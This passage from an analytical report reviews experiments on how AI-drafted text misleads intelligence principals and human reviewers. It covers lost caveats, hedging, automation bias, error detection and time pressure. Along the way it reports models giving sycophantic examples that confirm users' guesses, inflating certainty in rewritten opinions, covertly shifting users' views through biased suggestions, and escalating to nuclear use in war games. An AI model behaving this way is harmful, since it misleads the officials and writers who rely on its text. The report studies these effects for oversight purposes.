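These results may conflict partly because Peters and Chin-Yee tested scope while Belem and colleagues tested certainty. The instructions were also worded differently, and a general request for accuracy doesn't specify which feature of the text to keep. An agency would have to test its exact instruction with the model and the kind of report it uses.

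The evidence on temperature is just as mixed. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at zero than at 0.7, and they recommend zero for high-stakes work. Belem and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero instead of 1 increased certainty distortion by 9 to 20 percent, mostly by making more sentences sound surer. A temperature of zero could therefore make a summary less likely to change "two crews" to "crews" but more likely to change "may" to "is".

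Changes in framing have also been hard to fix. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies and found none that worked for every problem. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model summarising product reviews, the best remedy was to make negative words less likely. This reduced the rate of framing changes only from 14.5 to 13.6 percent, and it raised the share of summaries that favoured the beginning of the text from 7.0 to 18.4 percent. In an intelligence summary, it could also remove a justified warning. Telling the model to be unbiased and keep the sentiment changed the rate of framing changes by less than a percentage point.

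### Whether a model's own hedges mean anything

A "possibly" in a briefing draft may come from the source or from the model, and the reader usually cannot tell which. A hedge added by the model could still be useful if the model used it consistently, for example whenever its own answer was uncertain. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions.

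Researchers estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question several more times. If 2 of 10 new answers contradicted the sentence, the model's confidence in it was 0.8. They then averaged the confidence values of all sentences containing a given hedge to find the hedge's typical value for that model and kind of question.

These values were fairly stable within one set of questions. When Liu and Cohan used them to predict the model's confidence on new questions of the same kind, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16. It rose to between 0.12 and 0.29 on other kinds of question. Different hedges also had similar values, so a model's choice between "possibly" and "probably" conveyed little about how sure it was.

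For Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the presence of a hedge was a more consistent signal than the choice of word. When Liu and Cohan compared each model's ranking of hedges across tasks, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.86, respectively, but these rankings included sentences without any hedge. When they left those sentences out, the correlations fell to 0.27 and 0.39.

The models were answering questions rather than summarising documents. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so even a perfectly consistent hedge would reflect the consistency of the model's answers rather than the quality of the driver's story. A principal should not read "likely" in a generated passage as ODNI's 55 to 80 percent probability unless an analyst chose the word.

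## Experiments on readers of generated text

A principal who reads "crews are fuelling missiles" cannot tell that the analyst wrote "may have started". The harm depends on whether the change in wording affects what the principal believes and chooses. The shoppers who read reframed product reviews changed what they said they would buy, but there was no correct choice to compare with theirs. Other experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can measure how much a text makes readers' answers less accurate. Most of the readers were online volunteers, and some were future army officers.

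### What readers think the model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. They took the model's confidence from the probabilities it calculates internally, which users normally don't see. The readers, 301 American volunteers, each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

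Readers generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. Part of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the set was unusually hard, and GPT-3.5 got only 55 percent of its questions right. A reader who expected the model's usual performance would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions.

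The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own confidence was higher for the right answer about 75 to 78 percent of the time. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer 59 to 60 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Readers who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the models' answers on it.

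In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose at each step, for all three models. Length also raised it. Readers trusted explanations of roughly 60 to 120 words most, explanations of about 30 words less, and a bare statement of the answer and how sure the model was least. The longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Extra background could therefore make a principal trust a briefing draft more, even if it adds no evidence for the draft's main claim.

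Since readers respond to hedges, a model could help them by hedging only when its confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, readers' confidence was closer to the model's accuracy. But no volunteer worked with a model that always hedged appropriately, and the models in Liu and Cohan's tests did not hedge consistently enough to help readers this way.

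Better hedging did not improve the volunteers' answers either. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. They could sense that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. A principal can also wait for more evidence, which the quiz did not allow.

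A model's confidence is also a limited guide to whether its answers are right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews tests of how well confidence signals separate right answers from wrong ones. On realistic factual questions, most results fall between 70 and 85 percent by the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used. Using such a signal to cut a model's error rate from 25 to 5 percent would mean discarding more than half of its correct answers. Even if a model's hedges matched its confidence perfectly, some errors would therefore still sound sure and many true statements would sound doubtful.

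### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of relying on one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from using a tool like a calculator, where people hand over one step and control the rest.

Shaw and Nave's three experiments used seven short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could choose whether to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation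 each time. Shaw and Nave also measured how people did without the chatbot.

| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Experiment 3, no reward | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

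In experiment 2, the chatbot columns cover only people who opened the chatbot at least twice, so the gap looks wider than in the other experiments.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those who had the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed its right answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong ones 80 percent of the time. The 80 percent overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. A better measure is the drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent, or about 14 percentage points. This average includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. If wrong advice had no effect on those puzzles, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people did open it.

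The difference between right and wrong advice was large (Cohen's h of 0.81, where 0.8 is conventionally large). People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77 versus 65 on a 100-point scale), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Receiving more wrong answers did not significantly lower their confidence.

Participants in Shaw and Nave's research seem not to have noticed the AI's errors. This is harder to fix than knowingly relying on a wrong text, since a person who knows that it is wrong can at least tell someone. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* incorrectly describes the research as finding that users rely on AI even when they know it is wrong.

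The second experiment is relevant to crises because half of its 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy by similar amounts with and without the chatbot. It did not make people who asked for advice significantly more likely to follow it when it was wrong (72 percent with the limit, 75 percent without).

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. But rewards and feedback also helped people working without the chatbot. With wrong advice, the rewarded group scored 19 points lower than it did without the chatbot, while the unrewarded group scored 12 points lower. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that motivating people this way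 reduces the harm from wrong advice, even though they reject it more often.

Participants who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed it less, but in the second the test scores made no significant difference. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday AI use.

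### True examples that fit the reader's guess

A text can also mislead when everything in it is true. Suppose an official thinks missile launchers are equally likely to be preparing for an attack or an exercise, and asks a model whether they are preparing to fire. The model returns four genuine reports, each twice as likely before an attack as before an exercise. An official who treats them as a fair sample multiplies the odds by 2 four times and gets a 94 percent probability of attack. But if the model was just as likely to find four such reports before an exercise, the probability should stay at 50 percent.

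Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analysed this problem mathematically. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. Let d₀ be the evidence that a user starts with and h any explanation of it. The user states a guess, chosen in proportion to how plausible each explanation seems, and the model replies with an example d₁ that it has selected to fit the guess. Averaged over many users and examples,

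p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀).

Each user sees one fitting example after another and becomes surer of their original guess, but the users as a group get no closer to the truth. This happens even to unbiased users, as long as they assume that the examples are a fair sample.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a classic puzzle, in which 557 online volunteers saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, the volunteers guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, and GPT-5.1 then supplied another sequence. Every sequence was supposed to obey the rule, but the model chose them differently for different groups.

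| How the model chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no special instruction, the model affected people much as it did when told to confirm their guesses. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" would tend to see 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the real rule.

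Most people who saw random sequences still failed to find the rule. They mainly learned that their first guess was wrong, which would be useful to a principal too. The fall in their confidence is a little uncertain because 16 percent left before giving a final rating, compared with 2 percent of those who saw confirming sequences. The task was also abstract, with nothing at stake, and the typical volunteer finished in about five minutes.

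Selecting reports that agree with the user's guess is most worrying when officials question a model themselves, like The Cipher Brief's hypothetical commander in the half-hour before a meeting. An ordinary faithfulness test would also miss the problem, because every report in the answer is real. Asking "what do the reports say about the launchers?" reveals less of the user's guess than "are they preparing to fire?", although Batista and Griffiths did not test different questions.

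### Future officers and a military task

The largest experiment on automation bias in a national-security setting was run in 2022, before most military use of language models. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the results from 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The survey attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

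People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. After advice from the algorithm, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about the technology. But changing an answer was sometimes right, so these figures show how much people relied on the advice rather than how often it misled them. People who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in ways the survey did not measure.

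People changed their answers more often for the human analyst than for the algorithm when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing. The effect of the advice's source was therefore less simple than the term "automation bias" suggests.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports giving the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. It compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier rounds, which could be answered by looking carefully at the picture, cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians.

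These percentages understate the danger because they also count rounds with correct advice. When the advice was wrong, the estimates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two.

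Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would suggest that undue distrust is a bigger problem than undue trust. This figure is doubtful because the number of rounds they analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis therefore probably includes many rounds in which the person's first answer already matched the advice and they had no reason to change it.

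Training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment cannot establish this because they were not randomly assigned to West Point. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the survey three years earlier, before chatbots were widespread. After Kahn and colleagues controlled for the other differences, knowledge and experience of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, so lessons about AI may not have protected the cadets. General military training, motivation or the academy's selection of students could each have contributed.

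The effect of rank remains untested, because the cadets were about 22 years old and had not yet commanded anyone. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments on mid- and late-career officers. According to their review, earlier surveys found that some military respondents trust AI in principle but take a conservative view of its proper use. Those surveys recorded opinions rather than behaviour, and an officer who favours strict oversight may still accept a fluent paragraph late at night.

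Identifying an aircraft also differs from reading a briefing because the cadets could compare the advice with the picture in front of them, whereas a principal often has only the text. The cadets also received explicit advice, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system has not alerted them. A principal makes this kind of error when they overlook a doubt because the generated summary left it out.

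### War games with models as players

In a separate group of experiments, language models run imaginary states. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier war games in which five models chose among 27 options, from negotiation to attack, over a simulated 14-day crisis. All five were prone to escalate suddenly, in some cases to the use of nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a tournament of simulated nuclear crises between versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini.

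These games show what models choose when they make the decisions, which is useful to anyone considering asking one for a recommendation. They do not show how people respond to a model's text, because no person reads it before the decision. A model that escalates as a player might still write a careful summary, and one that plays cautiously might leave out a caveat. Testing the effect of briefings would require a war game in which human players read generated text and then make the decisions.

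### Do the results apply to principals?

There are good reasons to expect senior officials to resist a misleading text better than volunteers do. They often know the subject, while most of Steyvers and colleagues' readers lacked the knowledge to correct the model. They have advisers who can challenge a claim, as Scowcroft and Gates did with the president's briefers. Their errors also have far greater consequences than losing 20 cents, and even that small reward, combined with feedback, doubled how often people rejected wrong answers. People under stress can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification.

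Several of these protections are weaker than they look. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, readers who felt knowledgeable were no better at judging the model. Advisers help only if some of them have seen evidence that the summary left out. The people whom Shaw and Nave rewarded also learned within seconds whether each answer was right, but a president who acts on a false report may not find out for months that it was false.

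Other conditions in government could make overreliance worse than in the laboratory. A volunteer can check the price of a ball with simple arithmetic, but a principal cannot tell from a briefing whether a driver saw two launchers leave. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was also wrong about half the time, whereas a tool that an intelligence agency keeps using will probably be right much more often. That accuracy would help with most decisions but may make people less alert to the tool's occasional errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

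The basic effect of wording probably carries over to crisis decisions. As in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, it is reasonable to believe a flat statement more than a hedged one, so intelligence and experience would not remove the effect. But we can't tell from a puzzle about a bat and a ball how many percentage points a lost caveat would add to a president's estimate of the chance of an attack, or whether that would change an order.

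Simplified tasks can also give misleading results about the models themselves. In their July 2026 survey of research on AI and open-source intelligence, Palmieri and colleagues describe a multiple-choice test on which GPT-4o scored 91 percent and human cybersecurity experts averaged 72 percent. But when other researchers had models follow an analyst's real workflow, from sorting reports to drafting an assessment, none produced reports good enough for analysts to accept. Palmieri and colleagues found much more research on collecting and analyzing information than on verifying it, reporting it or using it in decisions.

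A more direct experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis file with one of two summaries, identical except that one keeps the caveats. Researchers could compare the officials' estimates of how likely an attack is, their requests for more evidence and their choices. Half of each group could also have an adviser who has read the original reports, which would show how much advisers reduce the error caused by missing caveats.

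## Experiments on reviewers working against the clock

A reviewer is more likely than a principal to catch a faulty sentence, because reviewers are assigned to look for faults and can usually open the sources. Experiments suggest that reviewers still miss many errors, and a deadline gives them less time to look. In the experiment most similar to editing briefing drafts, physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors in replies that AI had written for them. Nearly all the evidence comes from medicine, and comparable experiments on legal drafts, translations or intelligence reports are hard to find.

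### Errors planted in drafts

Many American patients write to their doctors through a website, and some health systems use generative AI to draft the replies. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary-care physicians to review and edit 18 such drafts before "sending" them to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

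- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed the errors in an average of 66.6 percent of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of them (65 percent) missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35 and 45 percent sent each faulty draft without any edits, so at least a fifth edited the draft but left the error in. Edits to a briefing draft are therefore poor evidence that someone checked its claims.

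Afterwards, 90 percent of the physicians said that they trusted the AI's drafts and 75 percent thought them safe to use.

With only 20 physicians and four errors, the average is imprecise. Biro and colleagues also had no comparison group that wrote replies from scratch, so some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without an AI draft. But the physicians had an advantage over many reviewers of briefings, because each patient's message was short and they knew from their training what a good reply should contain.

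A catch rate of one-third is well below the 60 percent assumed in the earlier illustration of a draft with forty claims. At the lower rate, the chance that at least one distortion gets through would rise from 38 percent to about 55 percent.

Reviewers did somewhat better in other studies. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), clinicians checking medical summaries unaided found 50.4 percent of the omissions. The study was preliminary, with only 75 reviews, and Fox and colleagues call the figure an optimistic upper bound because the clinicians had the source document alongside. They also cite a test in which twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8 percent of missing words in text, with individual rates from 42 to 92 percent. A missing word often leaves a broken sentence, which is easier to notice than a missing fact.

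Human review has worked much better on notes dictated to speech-recognition software. It reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, according to *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare. This may be partly because a misheard word often makes the sentence nonsensical. A language model's errors usually read well, so the text gives reviewers no reason to stop.

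Researchers cannot always tell how many errors a reviewer should have found. Fox and colleagues describe a study in five countries in which clinicians found errors in 6.2 percent of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 percent of the same notes. Either the clinicians missed most of the errors or the software counted many harmless differences as errors, and the researchers published both figures rather than choose one.

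### A ten-second countdown

Unlike Biro and colleagues, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) compared different time limits in *Stuck on Suggestions*, although their participants judged images rather than text. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an estimate from an AI system. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

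The experiment used a real AI system, whose estimates were badly off for about half of the images. Rosbach and colleagues counted a judgement as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the share of tumour cells that a common genetic test requires. In the table, average errors are in percentage points, and reliance ranges from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it fully).

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
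|---|---|---|
| Average error, expert alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error, expert with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Time pressure made the experts more reliant on the AI and less accurate on their own, though the effect on unaided accuracy was only just significant. It did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but when they abandoned one under time pressure, their new estimates were further from the truth. That difference may be due to chance, since it rests on only 38 cases.

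The rate of overturned judgements, about 7 percent, understates the danger of wrong advice because the 280 judgements in each column include many where the AI was right. On the other hand, some reversals may not be due to the AI, since people who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes change their minds anyway.

The AI brought the average estimate closer to the truth, but after its input, judgments about the 25 percent threshold changed from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right only 29 times. A principal who would raise the alert level above a certain probability of attack faces a similar problem, because estimates that are better on average can still lead to more wrong decisions.

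Other experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit lowered accuracy on puzzles without making people significantly more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied on automation more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. They also note that pathologists feel pressed by the number of cases waiting rather than by a clock on the screen, and the same is probably true of staff who receive new reports while they are still checking the last draft. Overall, the evidence that time pressure makes people less accurate is stronger than the evidence that it makes them accept a larger share of a machine's errors.

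### What a reviewer can read in twenty minutes

A reviewer of a briefing has to read, whereas an expert can take in a whole tissue image at a glance. Suppose a model has condensed 40 pages of reports into one page, and the reviewer has 20 minutes. At two minutes a page, the reviewer can read ten pages, a quarter of the reports.

One sentence in the 40 pages explains that the supply officer heard about the launchers from a driver. If the draft leaves this out and gives no hint of where to look, the reviewer has a 25 percent chance of reading the right page. The reviewer must also notice that the draft needed the sentence. If that happens half of the time, roughly the rate at which clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study found omissions, the chance of catching the missing caveat falls to about one in eight. If the draft omits two caveats from different pages, the reviewer has about a 6 percent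 chance of reading both pages.

Inventions can be much quicker to find than omissions. If the draft contains ten claims, each with a page reference, the reviewer can look up all ten in the same 20 minutes. If the draft cites page 12 for a claim that the launchers are carrying nuclear warheads, the reviewer can turn to that page and find no warheads. The time needed for these checks depends mainly on the length of the draft. If another 40 pages of reports arrive and the draft stays at one page, checking its claims takes no longer, but finding what it leaves out takes twice as long because there is twice as much to read.

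This advantage depends on the page references. Without them, a reviewer who wants to be sure that no report mentions warheads must check all 40 pages. Searching for the word "warheads" helps but could miss a report that calls them "special munitions".

*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) argues that medicine wrongly prioritises hallucinations over omissions, because clinicians can guard against hallucinations by consulting the source but have no equivalent defence against omissions. All eight clinicians the lead author interviewed raised hallucinations as a concern, and the wider debate is almost entirely about them. The article concedes that no large study known to its authors has measured the harm from omissions in clinical AI tools, partly because omissions are hard to count. In three audits of AI-written clinical notes that Fox and colleagues cite, however,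 omissions made up between 54 and 86.3 percent of all errors.

However, experiments on people do not clearly show that omissions are harder to catch. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions and factual errors at roughly the same rate, about a quarter to a third of each. Fox and colleagues conclude that the poor detection of omissions they measured in judging models may be peculiar to machines. But the physicians could read each patient's entire message in a moment, while a reviewer looking for omissions may have to read 40 pages of reports. An experiment could settle whether this difference matters by giving reviewers the same draft with sources of different lengths.

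Real reviewers would choose their ten pages rather than pick them at random. An experienced one would start with source descriptions, footnotes and statements of confidence, where doubts tend to be. A reviewer who reads "crews are fuelling missiles" may also ask who saw them and trace that one claim back to the driver. Four reviewers could divide the 40 pages and read everything in 20 minutes, although the person who read about the driver would still have to notice that the draft had left him out. The best reviewer may be the analyst who wrote the original report, because they already know the caveat.

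A long source may also discourage people from checking at all. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. Thorough checking can use up the time that the model saved, so an office that adopts a drafting tool to save time in a crisis will be tempted to check less thoroughly. Clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-written note, according to *For the record*. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary detail in drafted replies to patients can leave physicians with more editing.

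### Rare errors as models improve

People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare than when it is common, even if each example is equally easy to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described it in visual searches in 2005. Training does not remove it. *Too Much of the Same* (2026), a paper on dividing decisions between people and AI, cites later work by Wolfe and others in which newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets.

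Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. The students knew in advance what proportion were cancerous. When it was only 10 percent, they missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells on average. When cancerous cells were more common, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms. Earlier research attributes the effect to a systematic bias in how people judge and respond, rather than to random lapses that would cancel out across a group.

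Adding more people therefore does not always help. When Epping and colleagues combined the students' answers by majority vote, the miss rate at 10 percent prevalence rose with the number of votes, up to the maximum of seven. If each student has a 48.9 percent chance of recognising a cancerous cell, and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three students has only a 48.4 percent chance of recognising it.

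A briefing office could avoid this problem by sending a draft back whenever any one reviewer objects. With the same miss rate and independent errors, three reviewers would all overlook a fault only about 13 percent of the time. But a shared expectation that the drafts are sound would make their errors less independent. The rule would also produce more false alarms, which waste time when reviewers are working to a deadline.

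The effect matters more as models improve, because reviewers will see fewer errors. For example, a hypothetical office produces 1,000 drafts a year and replaces its model.

| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 200 | 50 |
| Share of these that reviewers miss | 30% | 60% |
| Faulty drafts that reviewers catch | 140 | 20 |
| Faulty drafts that get through | 60 | 30 |

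The new model makes a quarter as many errors, but the number that reach the principal falls only by half. If the office assumed that its reviewers would keep catching 70 percent of errors, it would expect 15 faulty drafts to get through, but 30 do. The better model is still safer, because even if the reviewers caught nothing, 50 faulty drafts would get through, compared with 60 before.

In Biro and colleagues' experiment, 4 of the 18 drafts (22 percent) were faulty. The researchers suggest that the many sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, physicians using a tool that makes such errors in 2 percent of drafts might catch an even smaller share of them.

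Epping and colleagues also found a partial remedy in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. In every group, 20 percent of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in other images that came with feedback on whether people had labelled them correctly. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of these feedback images were cancerous than when 20 percent were. By analogy, reviewers might stay more alert if their practice drafts contained many known errors. But sorting cells is simpler than editing a briefing, so the effect may not be equally large for reviewers.

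### When the reviewer is also the author

People should find it easiest to check a text about their own opinion, since they need no documents to do so. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, tested this with 1,501 British adults, who each wrote paragraphs on political questions such as healthcare or immigration. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version of each paragraph from the person's numerical rating, bullet points or full text. The researchers asked the participants to edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

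The writers edited the AI's paragraphs only 23 percent of the time, and most of the edits were minor. About 10,000 other people then rated the texts without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. On 100-point scales, the writers came across as 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in the AI versions than in their own paragraphs.

The model inflated certainty most in the texts that contained the most doubt, and the people who had those doubts approved the changes. The confidence expressed in the text rose 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom for confidence, and 2.6 points for those near the top. The distortions were smaller but still present when the model had the writer's full paragraph and only had to improve or rewrite it, which is closer to how an analyst would use a model.

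Röttger and colleagues also considered whether the writers hadn't noticed the distortion. In a second study, with 669 people, some writers saw a warning before they edited, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text. In the main study, the writers preferred the AI's version to their own in 63 percent of cases, although most disliked the idea of appearing more extreme. They may have accepted some distortion in exchange for clearer prose. An analyst who has to defend each "likely" to colleagues has more reason to object, but a tired analyst will also find a clear and confident paragraph appealing.

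A model can also change what the writer thinks. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of an issue. The participants' opinions moved towards that side, and most did not notice the assistant's bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). The researchers got the same result with a second topic.

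*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) repeated this on a larger scale, with 2,582 participants in two experiments. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons while a biased assistant offered to complete their sentences. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved nearly half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Even participants who accepted none of the suggestions shifted, and the suggestions had more effect than static text.

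Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci had expected a reduction because such warnings have protected people against misinformation in earlier research.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation based on interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 AI-assisted writing sessions. Much of the writers' work was reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them. They often saw a suggestion before they had finished thinking, then developed the model's idea instead of their own. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the final text.

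If the same thing happens in an intelligence office, an analyst who has drafted with a model will be a weaker check on the result than a reviewer who has not seen the model's suggestions. If the model keeps suggesting that the launchers are preparing for an attack, the analyst may reject each sentence and still come to see an attack as more likely, then review the finished draft with that view in mind. However, the experiments used deliberately biased assistants and questions of value, and an analyst with firm evidence about a garrison may be harder to sway than a volunteer with a loose opinion on the death penalty.

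### When reviewers do better

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the results of research on people supervising AI as mixed, and cites cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. Expertise is one factor that helps them do so.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

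| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right, but when they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did about twice as well as the others. Even so, they got more than half of those mammograms wrong. An agency that tested its reviewers only on sound drafts would therefore not learn which of them could catch a bad one. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, the more experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI's estimates.

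Access to other information may help even more. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined call workers in child welfare who decided which reports needed a closer look. An algorithm gave each report a risk score, and some of the displayed scores were wrong. The workers overrode the algorithm more often when its score was badly miscalculated, and they chose a closer look for around 30 percent of the cases with the lowest displayed scores. They were no less likely to act when the displayed score was too low, even by more than 12 points. They could do this because they had information about the case beyond the score. A reviewer who has only the model's draft has no such information, but one who has spent the week reading the raw reports may notice an odd claim without looking it up.

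In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), people who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. A named reviewer who has to sign each briefing draft might therefore check it more carefully, but the experiment predates language models.

The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study seemed reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first judgement, whether the AI was right or wrong. This distrust protected them from many of the AI's errors, but it also led them to reject some useful corrections. A reviewer who distrusts every generated sentence would have a similar problem, and under a deadline might delay an accurate warning.

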